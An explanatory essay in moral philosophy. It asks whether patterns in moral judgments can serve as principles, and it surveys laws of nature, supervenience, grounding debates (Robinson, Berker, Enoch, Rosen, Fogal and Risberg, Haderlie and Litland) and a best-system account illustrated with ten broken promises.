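# Moral Patterns and Moral Rules: Whether Regularities Found in Moral Judgments Can Do the Work of Principles

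## What rules, laws of nature and generalisations are, and what moral principles are asked to do

A moral principle is a general moral claim, such as the claim that people ought to keep their promises, which its holders take to explain, guide or justify verdicts on particular acts. Much of moral philosophy has been a search for such principles, or for one ultimate principle behind them all. A smaller tradition doubts that morality depends on principles, and can draw on Aristotle, who thought that generalisations in ethics hold only for the most part. Some of the doubt arises because people learn a great deal about right and wrong from cases, often without being able to state a rule that covers what they have learned. It is not obvious how much a principle would add to this knowledge.

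In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give an example of how added facts can change a moral verdict. Breaking a promise is wrong, but breaking it to save a life is right, and breaking it to save one life is wrong if many other people die as a result. Each step adds one non-moral fact that reverses the previous verdict. Most people follow the example easily, but writing down the rule they followed is harder. "Breaking a promise is wrong" fails when a life is at stake, and "breaking a promise is wrong except to save a life" fails when many others die as a result. One can add another exception, but another awkward case is likely to follow. Killing raises the same problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives self-defence as an exception to the rule against killing, and overreaction in self-defence as an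 exception to that exception.

### Four kinds of general claim

"Breaking a promise is wrong" can be a claim of several sorts, and the differences are easier to see in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares the claim that every sphere of gold is less than a mile across with the same claim about uranium. Both are presumably true everywhere and at all times. It just happens that no gold sphere is that large, but uranium's critical mass, the amount at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, guarantees that there will never be a uranium sphere a mile across.

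The sentence about gold is an *accidental regularity*, a generalisation that happens to be true but explains nothing and has no bearing on cases that did not occur. "Everyone in this room is sitting" is another. For a moral example, suppose that every promise broken in a certain village last year was broken out of laziness. Then every broken promise in the village last year was wrongly broken. This is true only by accident, because if the village doctor had missed a promised lunch to reach a dying patient, she would have been right to break her promise. Being restricted to one place or time is not what makes a generalisation accidental. The gold sentence has no such restriction, while Galileo's law of free fall applies only on Earth and still seems to be a law.

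The sentence about uranium is arguably a *law of nature*, or at least a consequence of one. A moral counterpart would be a claim that, if true, would not be true by accident. The usual example is act utilitarianism, the principle that an act is right if it maximises utility (roughly, total well-being). Laws do not need instances; Newton's first law, for example, concerns bodies on which no force acts, and there are no such bodies. Many philosophers think that a moral law would also remain true in a world with no agents, and so no right or wrong acts.

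Philosophers disagree about what makes a law more than an accident. On a *governing account*, laws make the particular facts what they are. Hildebrand, in *Non-Humean theories of natural necessity*, compares nature to a deck of cards in perfect order. Anyone who found such a deck would suspect that somebody had arranged it, and defenders of governing accounts think that something imposes order on nature too.

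On the *best-system account*, which David Lewis developed from ideas in Mill and Ramsey, laws are part of a summary of the facts. They are the axioms of the true system that best balances simplicity against strength, meaning how much information the system carries. Taking every truth as an axiom would make a system very strong but also extremely complicated. A system whose only axiom is that 2 + 2 = 4 would be simple but carry almost no information.

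Hildebrand stresses that the two camps can agree about which equations are laws and still disagree about what makes them laws. Moral philosophers have borrowed both views. Some think that principles make acts right, while others think that principles are the best summary of which acts are right.

An *exceptionless rule* is a general claim that holds in every case it covers. One counterexample refutes it, as a single body accelerating with no force acting on it would refute Newton's first law. A claim can have no exceptions without being a law, as the gold sentence shows. In ethics, the exceptionless reading of "don't break your promises" is that every act of breaking a promise is wrong overall, whatever else can be said for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls this the absolute conception of a principle. Anyone who accepts the second verdict in the promise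 example has to reject the exceptionless reading.

Most general claims that people use are weaker. "Other things being equal, smoking causes cancer" is still true if some smokers never get cancer. Philosophers call a claim that is true despite having exceptions a *ceteris paribus* or *defeasible* generalisation. Outside fundamental physics, scientists rely on these generalisations to explain, to predict, and to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* describes. A known risk is that such a generalisation is empty, because "other things being equal" may only mean "unless it doesn't". For example, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, other things being equal, but not if somebody is hammering on its ends, and nobody can list in advance everything else that might interfere.

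The moral version, "other things being equal, breaking a promise is wrong", can mean two things. The stricter meaning is that breaking a promise always counts against an act, though other features may outweigh it. Philosophers call this a contributory or *pro tanto* principle. In the promise example, the broken promise counts against the act throughout, but the rescued life outweighs it, until the further deaths tip the balance back. Such a principle allows exceptions to the overall verdict, but not to the claim that promise-breaking counts against an act. The looser meaning allows cases where the feature does not count at all. For example, when the rules of a bluffing game permit players to lie to each other, it is hard to see that a lie is even slightly wrong.

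### Four jobs for a principle

Philosophers and ordinary speakers expect several things of a moral principle, whatever kind of claim it is, and do not always notice that these expectations differ.

Moral principles are expected, among other things, to explain why an act is wrong. Robinson (2008), in *Moral Principles Are Not Moral Laws*, uses his own marriage as an example. He is obliged to be faithful to his wife because he promised to be, and people ought to keep their promises. Mere regularities cannot provide this kind of explanation. Suppose that all the coins in his pocket are pennies and that one of them is named Penny. The general fact does not explain why Penny is a penny, since Penny's being a penny is part of what that fact consists in. Bhogal makes a related point in *Moral Principle Explanations of Supervenience*. If a great many lies all turn out to be wrong insofar as they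 are lies, that can hardly be a coincidence. It is natural to suppose that a principle explains the pattern, much as physicists suppose that a law explains why massive bodies attract each other.

Berker (2019), in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, argues that moral principles do not themselves explain why an act is wrong. On his view, the act's non-moral features fully account for its wrongness, and the principle is useful because it identifies those features. "Explaining" can therefore mean being part of what makes an act wrong or, more modestly, identifying what makes it wrong. A substitute for a principle could do the second much more easily than the first.

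People also use principles to settle cases that have not arisen. Robinson's neighbours are away and somebody else is feeding their cats, so he does nothing wrong by leaving the cats alone. If he had promised to feed them, it would have been wrong not to, as anyone can infer from the principle that people ought to keep their promises. The generalisation that all the coins in his pocket are pennies supports no such inference, since the quarter on his desk would not have been a penny if he had put it in his pocket. Robinson also claims, more contentiously, that the principle makes the verdict on the imaginary case true. The inference is useful even without that claim, because people deciding what to do are considering acts that nobody has done yet.

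The third job is guiding choice, which a principle can fail to do even if it explains well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives an example from the stock market, where success is buying low and selling high. This explains why one investor did well and another badly, but it is useless as advice because nobody knows at the time of buying whether the price is low. "Have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice, though it does not define success.

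A *standard* is a principle meant to explain why acts are right or wrong, and a *guide* is one meant to help people decide what to do. Utilitarians have relied heavily on this distinction. Most of them treat the principle of utility as a standard and leave daily decisions to the familiar maxims about promises, lies and theft, which they regard as rules of thumb that work well enough for normal human beings. Some even say the principle of utility implies that people should reject it, since those who tried to live by it would produce less utility than those who did not. Kant seems to have wanted one principle for both purposes. His categorical imperative, which in one version forbids acting on any maxim that one could not will as a universal law, is meant to be both the deepest explanation of why acts are wrong and a test that a conscientious person can apply. A guide can still be helpful if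 it leaves plenty to judgment.

People also use moral principles to justify their verdicts to others. Suppose two people disagree about whether a friend was right to break her promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism sketches the traditional picture, in which they first sort out the facts, then try to agree on the principles and which of them are relevant, and finally work out what those principles imply about the case. A principle gives the other person something to examine. It also exposes the speaker to a charge of inconsistency. Someone who condemns lies to friends but excuses lies to strangers is not applying "don't lie". He could retreat to "don't lie to your friends", which he does apply consistently, but then he has to defend that principle as impartial, and it is not clear that he can. People who do without principles have to justify their verdicts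 some other way, usually by comparison with a simpler case, and it is disputed whether that is enough.

### Supervenience and the list of every case

Nearly all moral philosophers accept the *supervenience* of moral facts on non-moral facts, which means that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. At first sight, this general connection seems to settle the question of principles. Supervenience is also used outside ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* introduces it with a perfect forger, who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy is still a forgery, because El Greco did not paint it, but it cannot differ from the original in any property that depends only on the arrangement of the pigment. In ethics, the non-moral facts include an act's history, circumstances and consequences. If one person rightly breaks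 a promise to save a life, and another does exactly the same in exactly the same circumstances, with exactly the same results, the second person is also right.

Bhogal gives a common formal statement:

□(∀F ∈ M) ∀x (Fx → (∃G ∈ N)(Gx ∧ □∀y(Gy → Fy)))

M is the set of moral properties, N is the set of natural (non-moral) ones, and the box means "necessarily". In words, anything that has a moral property F also has some natural property G such that, necessarily, whatever has G has F. The formula does not limit how complicated G may be.

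We can use supervenience to build something that looks very like a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for whole worlds, but the same steps work for single acts. We describe a wrong act and all its circumstances in non-moral terms, and call the description D1. By supervenience, any act that fits D1 is wrong. We then describe every other possible wrong act in the same way, and join the descriptions into one enormous conditional: if an act fits D1 or D2 or D3, and so on without end, then it is wrong. As long as some acts are wrong, supervenience guarantees that this conditional is true, necessary and without exceptions.

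Hardly anybody counts it as a moral principle. Neither *generalists*, who think that morality or moral thought depends on principles, nor *particularists*, who deny this, think it settles their dispute in the generalists' favour. They object that the descriptions are full of irrelevant details, so that the entry for a broken promise would include the weather and the colour of the promiser's coat, and that the "or" joining the descriptions may connect acts with nothing else in common. They also object that the whole thing explains nothing, and Berker's general point that one fact can necessitate another without explaining it applies here. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* records a similar old worry that when two sets of properties vary together, this may be a sign that one determines the other, but it is not the same as one determining the other.

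The list also does badly at most of the four jobs. In a sense it settles every case that has not arisen, since every possible wrong act is on it, but nobody could consult it before acting. Justifying a verdict by citing the entry for that case would only repeat the verdict with a great many facts attached. So people want more from a principle than a true and necessary connection between the facts and the verdicts, even one that covers every case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that the descriptions on the list must have something in common, because otherwise nobody could learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples. Particularists dispute this, and the argument depends on what people learn when they learn a moral word.

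### Patterns in acts and patterns in judgments

Moral philosophers usually use *pattern* to mean that "something in common". It is whatever the cases falling under a moral word share that lets someone apply the word to new cases, whether or not anyone can state it. But "moral pattern" can refer to two different things.

What wrong acts have in common is a pattern among acts, which may differ from the pattern in what people call wrong. The promise example appeared above as three claims about acts, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith tell it as the history of an opinion: we learn that an act involved breaking a promise and judge it wrong, withdraw that judgment when we hear about the life, and return to it when we hear about the other deaths. The two versions match if our judgment is good and differ if it is not. Suppose the members of a community see nothing wrong in breaking promises to foreigners.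 "A broken promise is wrong unless the other party is a foreigner" may then fit their judgments perfectly, and an observer could use it to predict their next judgment, but it would not follow that foreigners have no claim on them.

Patterns among judgments also differ from patterns among wrong acts because only wrongness supervenes on the non-moral features of acts. Two acts alike in every non-moral respect must be alike morally, but a judge can condemn one and excuse the other because of fatigue, mood or the order in which she hears the cases. A pattern among judgments can therefore be loose, or contain mistakes, in ways that a pattern among wrong acts cannot. But it is much easier to study, because anyone can ask people what they think, whereas nobody can collect wrong acts without first relying on somebody's judgment about which acts are wrong.

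Someone might learn one of these patterns well enough to apply it to new cases, yet be unable to put it into words. Which of the four jobs could the pattern then do: explain why breaking the promise was wrong, settle cases that have not arisen, guide a person deciding whether to keep her word, or justify the verdict to the people she let down?

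## The view that moral principles make acts right

Many philosophers think that moral principles are part of what makes acts wrong, and that even a complete record of wrong acts would leave this part out. On this view, the principle about promises helps make it wrong to break one, roughly as a law of nature, on the governing account, helps make a stone fall. The best-known arguments for the view come from the philosophy of science. Fred Dretske (1977) and David Armstrong (1983) argued that laws of nature cannot be mere regularities, and Robinson adapts their arguments to morality.

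### What regularities cannot do

Two of Robinson's three arguments rest on the contrast between moral principles and the pennies in his pocket. If somebody asks why it was wrong for Mark David Chapman to murder John Lennon, "because killing is wrong" seems to be a real answer. But if "killing is wrong" were only a list of particular killings that were wrong, Lennon's murder would be one item on the list, and the list could no more explain why it was wrong than the contents of Robinson's pocket could explain any one of the pennies. The list would also have no bearing on acts that nobody performed, such as breaking a promise to feed the neighbours' cats.

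Robinson's remaining argument is about necessity. Unless there was coercion or something else unusual, a promise necessitates an obligation to keep it, so whether the person has that obligation is not a matter of luck. Robinson calls this connection between a particular promise and a particular obligation moral necessity, and he denies that it comes from logic or from the meanings of words. Something has to ground the connection, and the obvious candidate is the principle that people ought to keep their promises. A regularity is a poor candidate because regularities can hold without any necessary connection, as in Robinson's pocket example. Philosophers who follow Hume in treating laws of nature as regularities deny that there are any necessary connections between distinct things.

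Robinson does not claim to have refuted every view on which principles are generalisations. Some generalisations might be special, or "lawlike", and so able to do what the generalisation about the coins cannot. But he thinks defenders of this view must say what makes them special, and can't simply define the lawlike ones as those that explain, support and necessitate. He considers several candidates, including best-system theories and generalisations with exceptions, and finds the same difficulty with each. Suppose a defender says that "people ought to keep their promises" explains an obligation because it depicts a real relation by which promises create obligations. The relation then explains the obligation, and the generalisation explains it only indirectly. Robinson concludes that the relation, or whatever lies behind it, has the better claim to be the principle.

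Robinson suggests three things that principles might be instead. They could be rules in the strict sense, such as divine commands, precepts of reason or the rules of a society. A rule of baseball meets all his requirements for a principle. A batter with three strikes is out because the rule is "three strikes and you're out", and the same rule makes it true that the runner on first base would have been out if she had got a third strike before her hit. Principles could also be relations between universals, which Armstrong thought lay behind the laws of nature. A universal is a property that many things share, and the principle about promises would link two of them, being the keeping of a promise and being obligatory. Robinson himself thinks that principles are dispositions, or powers. Glass has the power to break when something hits it. Similarly, he thinks, people have the power to put themselves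 under obligations by promising, and to put everyone else under an obligation not to kill them.

This depends on the premise that principles explain obligations and make claims about them true. Robinson supports the premise mostly by appealing to how people talk about right and wrong and to what moral philosophers have said they were looking for. Mill, for example, wanted a first principle that would be "the source of obligation". Someone who doubts the premise can agree that Robinson's wedding vow explains his obligation to his wife and still ask what the principle adds to that explanation.

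### The principle as part of the ground

Recent defenders of the view answer that question in terms of *grounding*, the relation between a fact and the facts in virtue of which it holds. Grounding explains a fact non-causally. For example, a ball is red because it is crimson, but being crimson does not cause it to be red. The ball's being crimson fully grounds its being red, but only partly grounds its being red and round, which also depends on its shape.

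David Enoch and Gideon Rosen think that moral principles are among the grounds of particular obligations. In *How Principles Ground* (2019), Enoch gives the example of someone who ought to send off a paper by a deadline. Her promise to do so and the principle that people ought to keep their promises together ground this obligation. On this view, the promise is only part of what makes her obligated to send the paper, just as being crimson is only part of what makes the ball red and round.

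One of Berker's examples of an everyday "because" is that a boy cannot legally vote because he is only eight. Nobody would normally mention the statute that sets the voting age, but without it his age would not stop him from voting. It is natural to say that his age and the statute together make it illegal for him to vote, and that people leave out the statute because everyone takes it for granted. Somebody who says that an act was wrong "because she promised" may be leaving out a moral principle in the same way. The comparison is limited, however, because legislators pass statutes and can repeal them, whereas nobody passed the principle about promises. On many theories of law, a society's practices also explain why it has the laws it has, but philosophers who share Enoch's general outlook usually think that nothing explains the most basic moral principles.

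That outlook is *non-naturalism*, on which natural facts do not fully account for the moral facts. It is one of the main reasons for thinking that principles are grounds. W. D. Ross observed that a wrong act is always made wrong by something else about it. So if there are moral facts that natural facts do not account for, they are unlikely to be facts about the wrongness of particular acts, and seem much more likely to be general principles. But many philosophers who are not defending non-naturalism also assume that principles are grounds. According to Berker, G. A. Cohen relied on this assumption in arguing that the ultimate principles of justice do not depend on facts, and Barry Maguire relies on it in interpreting Hume's claim about "is" and "ought".

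Fogal and Risberg (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, add considerations that do not depend on any general outlook. They point out that it would be very odd to say that Joyce acted wrongly because she lied, but that there is nothing wrong with lying itself. They also point out that a list of all right and wrong acts, even all possible ones, would be incomplete as a moral theory, because we would still want to know why each act was on it. This is hard to deny, but it shows only that a moral theory should tell us what makes acts wrong. Enoch and Rosen need the stronger claim that the principle itself is among the things that make acts wrong.

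### Berker's dilemma

Berker argues that principles cannot be among those things. He asks what exactly a moral principle states, and finds two possible answers. The principle of utility, for example, could be either of these claims:

Plain version: Necessarily, an action is obligatory if and only if it maximises happiness.

"Because" version: Necessarily, an action is obligatory if and only if, and because, it maximises happiness.

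The plain version is only about which actions are obligatory across all possible worlds, while the "because" version is also about what makes them obligatory. Suppose the principle is true and a particular action maximises happiness. On the view that principles are grounds, these two facts together fully explain why the action is obligatory.

Berker thinks this explanation is very implausible if the principle is the plain version, and he argues for this in his seminar notes, *An Application in Metaethics* (2021), by reversing the explanation. The "if and only if" in the plain principle works in both directions and favours neither. So if "this action maximises happiness" and the plain principle together explain why the action is obligatory, it is hard to see why "this action is obligatory" and the plain principle should not together explain why it maximises happiness. But that would be absurd.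 If vaccinating a city maximises happiness, it does so because fewer people fall ill, not because the city council is obliged to do it.

Principles that run in only one direction have a similar problem. If breaking a promise is always wrong to some extent, then so, necessarily, is breaking a promise on a Tuesday. Yet nobody thinks the day of the week helps explain why it was wrong. The plain version of a principle is much shorter than the list we can build from supervenience, but it too guarantees the verdict without explaining it.

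The "because" version avoids this problem, since "because" works in only one direction. But Berker argues that it makes the principle redundant. The "because" must mean "fully because", since utilitarians claim to give everything that makes an action obligatory, not one factor among several. So if the principle is true, the fact that an action maximises happiness is enough by itself to make it obligatory. Falsehoods explain nothing, so the principle can help explain the obligation only if it is true. But in that case, the fact about happiness already explains the obligation fully. Berker accepts that some facts have redundant grounds, but he finds it implausible that moral principles, which seem to have a special part in explaining right and wrong, should have only a redundant one.

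The principle might instead explain why maximising happiness makes the action obligatory, without itself helping to make the action obligatory. Berker replies that generalisations do not explain their instances. For example, it is a necessary and general truth that whenever something is black, its being black makes it black or blue. But this truth does not explain why a particular ball's being black makes that ball black or blue. If anything, the particular instances explain the general truth.

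This is very close to what Robinson says about the pennies. Both philosophers think that a generalisation cannot explain the cases it covers. Robinson is sure that moral principles do explain their cases, so he infers that they are not generalisations. Berker takes principles to be generalisations of the "because" kind, so he infers that they do not explain why particular acts are right or wrong. He leaves open whether the same goes for legal rules and laws of nature.

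A defender of principles could try to avoid redundancy by making the principle refer to itself. The principle about promises would then be that whenever someone breaks a promise, the broken promise *and this very principle* together make the act wrong. Berker doesn't object to self-reference in general, since "This sentence has more than two words" is unproblematic. But he compares the new principle with "This sentence is true", where nothing outside the sentence settles whether it is true. To spell out the principle, we have to mention it again, and then again, without ever reaching a fact that could support the rest. None of the defenders discussed below wants such a principle, but Berker thinks some of them end up with one.

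### Enoch and Rosen on the dilemma

Enoch accepts the "because" version but denies that it makes the principle redundant. Following a proposal by Kit Fine, he distinguishes two kinds of grounding. The promise alone is the full *normative* ground of the obligation, and this is the kind of "because" that occurs inside the principle. The full *metaphysical* ground is the promise together with the principle, so the principle is still needed. Enoch thinks we have independent reason to accept the distinction, since it separates the ethical question whether people's reasons depend normatively on their desires from the metaethical question whether reasons depend metaphysically on desires.

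This reply leaves Enoch with two explanatory relations, and he has to say how they are connected. Berker compares them to being someone's descendant by blood and being someone's academic descendant, through a chain of doctoral supervisors. If normative and metaphysical grounding are as unrelated as that, it is mysterious why a principle about one should help to provide a ground of the other kind. Defining normative grounding as metaphysical grounding with the principle left unmentioned would make the account circular again, because the principle is itself about normative grounding and so its definition would lead back to the principle.

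Berker's notes report that Enoch proposes a connection between metaphysical and normative grounding that is not a definition. Enoch thinks it is in the nature of normative grounding that whenever a principle and some natural facts together metaphysically ground a moral fact, the natural facts alone normatively ground it. Berker objects that this posits a perfect match between the two relations without explaining it. Berker also objects that it assumes that the principle and the natural facts metaphysically ground the moral fact, which is the claim that needed defending. The second objection seems to me more serious, because many philosophers accept unexplained connections somewhere, but a connection that takes the disputed claim for granted cannot support it.

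Rosen keeps something closer to the plain version and denies that it fails to explain. He replaces "necessarily" with "as a matter of normative necessity", and claims that only some of the resulting generalisations are moral laws. Only these laws can combine with a natural fact to ground a moral one, which excludes generalisations such as the one about promises broken on a Tuesday. His account therefore depends on how he separates the laws from the other generalisations, and Berker discusses two of his proposals in his notes.

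Rosen proposes that the nature of wrongness supplies a list of features that could make an act wrong, and that a generalisation is a law only if its feature is on the list. The list has to include features that do not in fact make acts wrong, because when people disagree about what is wrong, neither side seems to be confused about what wrongness is. Berker objects with a story in which Gertrude kills Hugo when she did not need to kill him to save her own life. Suppose one theorist thinks that killing is always wrong, and another thinks that it is always wrong unless the killer has to do it to survive. The list then includes both being a killing and being a killing that the killer did not need for survival. If the first theorist is right, every killing is wrong, so every killing that the killer did not need for survival is also wrong. Rosen's proposal therefore implies that Gertrude's act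 is wrong in virtue of both features, although only the first theorist is right about what makes killing wrong.

Rosen's other proposal is, roughly, that the laws are the basic normative necessities, those that do not hold in virtue of others of the same form. He himself objects that there could be a world where it is a basic necessity that whatever causes pain is wrong, and also that whatever is wrong causes pain. The proposal would then imply that an act in that world causes pain partly because it is wrong, which again gets the explanation backwards.

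Replacing ordinary necessity with normative necessity has another drawback. Fogal and Risberg list Rosen among the philosophers who have questioned the usual claim that the moral supervenes on the natural. Many of these philosophers still hold that two acts alike in every natural respect must be alike morally, but they take the "must" to be only normative. They have to allow that, in some wider sense of "possible", an exact copy of a wrong act might not have been wrong.

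### Principles as links

Fogal and Risberg think Berker's argument goes wrong by sorting everything into what explains and what gets explained. They want a third category for the link between the two. Their model is causal explanation, in which a law of nature helps explain why a window broke but is not one of the causes. In the same way, they think, a moral principle helps explain why a lie was wrong without being a further fact alongside the lie.

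This lets them answer the charge of redundancy, because the principle is needed whatever "fully" means. If a full ground has to include the link, then the fact that an action maximises happiness is not a full ground of the obligation. If a full ground need not include the link, then that fact may well be a full ground, but the explanation still needs the principle to supply the link.

Their principles cannot be ordinary generalisations, however, since they agree that the instances of a generalisation explain it and not the other way round. They borrow a symbol from Martin Glazier and write the principle of utility like this:

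x maximises happiness ≪ₓ x is obligatory

The symbol ≪ₓ means, roughly, that facts of the kind on the left make facts of the kind on the right hold. The formula is general, but it is not a claim about all the actions there are, and it could be true even if no action ever maximised happiness. Similarly, the non-moral law that connects being crimson with being red would hold in a world without crimson things.

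Berker has two objections to this. The first is that English cannot express Glazier's symbol, which would be surprising if the symbol stood for something so basic. Fogal and Risberg reply with Carnap's comparison of natural language to a pocket knife, which is useful for many purposes but too crude for some. Berker's more serious objection is that a law of this kind, once we spell out what it is for, turns out to be a principle that mentions itself. Fogal and Risberg reply that the notion of a law is primitive, meaning that it cannot be defined in other terms, so there is no reason to accept Berker's paraphrase. This reply is consistent, but it gives their opponents little to examine.

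They also describe a way of doing without the symbol. "Lying is wrong yet widespread" sounds natural, and no single lie can be widespread, so the sentence seems to be about lying as a kind of act. Perhaps "wrong" applies primarily to kinds, and a particular act is wrong because it belongs to a wrong kind. "Lying is wrong" would then be a claim about one thing, the kind *lying*, rather than a generalisation. But lying on a Tuesday is also a kind of act, and presumably a wrong one. Fogal and Risberg admit that it is hard to say why "lying on a Tuesday is wrong" does not count as a principle.

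Fogal and Risberg's main reason for wanting principles that explain is supervenience. Suppose that certain natural features of Matti make him a good person. If Folke has exactly the same features, he must be good too. But if Matti's features fully explain his goodness without any principle, Fogal and Risberg see no reason to expect that the same features will make Folke good. It would be a kind of miracle if particular explanations lined up in this way for every possible person. A principle that connects the features to goodness, and that could not have been false, explains why Folke must be good too. The natural facts are the same in both cases and the principle cannot vary, so the moral facts must be the same.

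This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that principles hold only because of the particular cases. Berker mentions that view as a possibility but takes no stand on what explains the principles, so he could look for a different explanation. The argument also raises a problem for non-naturalists. They appeal to necessary principles to explain why the moral facts differ only when the natural facts do, but then have no explanation of why those principles are necessary. Fogal and Risberg accept this consequence and say that non-naturalists must accept it too.

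Whether a principle is a link or one of the grounds may also matter morally. *Moral laws and moral worth* compares the two kinds of non-naturalism in light of the common intuition that a person who does the right thing just because it is right usually deserves less credit than someone whose motive is more direct. For example, someone who visits a friend in hospital out of concern for the friend seems better than someone who goes because it is right. The paper argues that this intuition is harder to accommodate if the moral law is itself one of the grounds than if it only explains the connection between the grounds and the rightness. Critics have a related worry that non-naturalism in general makes acts wrong because of a peculiar item in the universe, when the reason ought to be something like the harm to the victim. Some non-naturalists reply that the worry disappears once we are clear about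 how moral laws ground moral facts. Van Doorn, in *A Tension in Some Non-Naturalistic Explanations of Moral Truths*, argues that this reply conflicts with other things non-naturalists need to say about moral laws.

### Principles as relations

Haderlie and Litland, in *Grounding Legalism*, reject an assumption behind both halves of the dilemma. Berker asks what a moral principle states, and so assumes it is a fact or a proposition, something a sentence can express. Haderlie and Litland think the laws behind moral facts are relations, not propositions. The utilitarian law is the relation that holds between the proposition that an action maximises happiness and the proposition that the same action is obligatory.

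They compare such laws to the parts of a machine that takes in propositions and produces the propositions they ground. One part takes two propositions and produces their conjunction, while another takes one proposition and produces a disjunction that includes it. A moral law would be a part that takes in "this action maximises happiness" and produces "this action is obligatory".

Haderlie and Litland also compare moral laws to rules of inference, which makes it easier to see how their account avoids redundancy. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but will not draw the conclusion until the rule of inference is added as another premise. Once Achilles adds it, the tortoise asks for a further rule to connect the longer list to the conclusion, and so on forever. The tortoise's mistake is to treat the rule as one more premise, when a rule is what takes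 us from premises to conclusion. If Haderlie and Litland are right, it is a similar mistake to treat a moral law as one more fact alongside the promise or the happiness.

They go further and suggest that grounding consists in such a law holding. For an action's maximising happiness to make it obligatory *just is* for there to be a law relating the two. The law is then not redundant, because without it there would be no grounding. It is not circular either, because the law is a relation and does not state anything about itself or anything else.

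The drawback is that we have to accept these relations without a definition. Haderlie and Litland call them "generative", because a law brings about the truth of one proposition when another is true, rather than merely holding between the two. They admit that they do not know how to define generative relations in general. This invites an old objection that David Lewis made to Armstrong, who had said that laws of nature are relations of "necessitation" between universals. Lewis replied that calling a relation "necessitation" does not show that it necessitates anything, just as being called Armstrong does not give a man mighty biceps. Haderlie and Litland answer that everyone who believes in grounding already accepts that one fact can necessitate a quite distinct fact. This is a fair reply to Berker, who believes in grounding, but it will not persuade a follower of Hume who doubts that any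 such connections exist.

Their reply also grants Berker much of what he wanted. They agree that the principle of utility, understood as a fact that we can state, plays no part in making any action obligatory. Only the relation does that, and they are happy to call it a "lawmaker" if others prefer to keep "law" for the statement. Robinson similarly argued that whatever lies behind a moral generalisation has a better claim to be the principle than the generalisation itself.

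If moral principles make acts right or wrong, a principle could do so even if nobody had ever put it into words. People's inability to state a rule for when it is wrong to break a promise would then not be evidence against such a principle. But it would not follow that the pattern they have learned is the principle, or that the pattern makes anything wrong. A person who always recognises a wrongly broken promise may be responding to such a principle, much as a good judge of distance responds to the distances between things, but her judgments would play no part in creating it.

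## The view that moral principles summarise the moral facts

Moral principles might instead depend on the cases they cover. On this view, which is modelled on the best-system account of laws of nature, particular acts are right or wrong to begin with, and a principle is an efficient way of recording which ones. Moral philosophers have mostly considered the idea only briefly, but its obvious attraction is that principles require nothing beyond right and wrong acts.

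### God's book of facts

In a 1928 note, Frank Ramsey suggested that even if we knew everything, we would still want to organise our knowledge as a deductive system, and that its general axioms would be the fundamental laws of nature. In David Lewis's 1973 version, the best system is the one that best balances simplicity and strength. Theorems (the consequences of the axioms) can also be laws, and if several systems tie for best, a law must belong to all of them.

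Beebee (2000), in *The Non-Governing Conception of Laws of Nature*, explains the idea with a story. God wants us to learn all the facts and writes them down one by one, but the book is far too long for anyone to learn. He then notices that all the facts satisfy *f* = *ma*. If he writes this equation at the front, under "Axioms", he can cross out the force on every object whose mass and acceleration are still in the book. He keeps adding axioms as long as they are worth the space. "Everyone now in Seminar Room E is a philosopher" is true but saves hardly any space, so he leaves it out, and it is not a law. The book might shrink to a few axioms and a description of how things started if the world is orderly, but it would be nearly all individual facts if the world is chaotic.

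On the moral counterpart that Robinson describes, moral principles are the axioms of the best systems of true moral generalisations.

### Ten broken promises

Suppose that people have only ever broken ten promises, and that all the verdicts in this table are true.

| | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna missed lunch with a friend to stay in bed | Wrong |
| 2 | Boris missed a friend's concert to watch football | Wrong |
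| 3 | Carla sold a book that she had promised to return | Wrong |
| 4 | Dev told a friend's secret to get a laugh | Wrong |
| 5 | Ella cancelled an evening's babysitting to go to a party | Wrong |
| 6 | Femi missed a meeting to pull a child out of a river | Not wrong |
| 7 | Greta left a wedding to drive a dying man to hospital | Not wrong |
| 8 | Hugo told a friend's secret to prevent a murder | Not wrong |
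| 9 | Ines kept a borrowed gun because its owner meant to kill his brother | Not wrong |
| 10 | Jonas let down one sister to keep an earlier promise to another | Not wrong |

One true system has a single axiom, that it is not wrong to break a promise if that is the only way to save a life. This decides four cases, those of Femi, Greta, Hugo and Ines. A larger system adds the axiom that it is wrong to break a promise merely to suit oneself, which decides five more cases, for a total of nine. The table itself is also a system, a ten-line list that decides all ten cases.

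All three systems are true, so we need another way to choose between them. A crude way is to count the lines God would need to write the whole book, including any verdicts the axioms don't cover. With the single axiom he needs seven lines, one for the axiom and six for the remaining verdicts. With two axioms he needs only three, because Jonas is the only person left over. The list takes ten. The two-axiom system is by far the shortest, so its axioms are the moral principles of this small world. Making Jonas's verdict a third axiom would not shorten the book, since it would add one line and remove another, and a sentence about one man is hardly a general principle.

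The account also handles promises broken on a Tuesday, which caused trouble for Rosen and for Fogal and Risberg. "It is wrong to break a promise on a Tuesday merely to suit oneself" is true, but it follows from the shorter axiom and would only make the book longer, so it is not an axiom and therefore not a principle. This works only if all principles are axioms. Lewis counts theorems as laws too, and a moral theory that followed him would have to count the Tuesday sentence as a principle.

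If we change one verdict, so that Boris did nothing wrong, then "It is wrong to break a promise merely to suit oneself" is false, and no true system can contain it. The best replacement might be the same sentence with an exception for watching football. This fact about Boris means that the principle that covered Anna's act is no longer a principle, even though nothing about Anna has changed and it was still wrong of her to stay in bed.

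### Which depends on which

Robinson thinks the account reverses the order of dependence, since the principles in the example depend on the verdicts they were meant to fix. He thinks this is one reason it is so tempting to regard morality as a system of rules, since rules like "three strikes and you're out" settle imaginary cases as well as actual ones.

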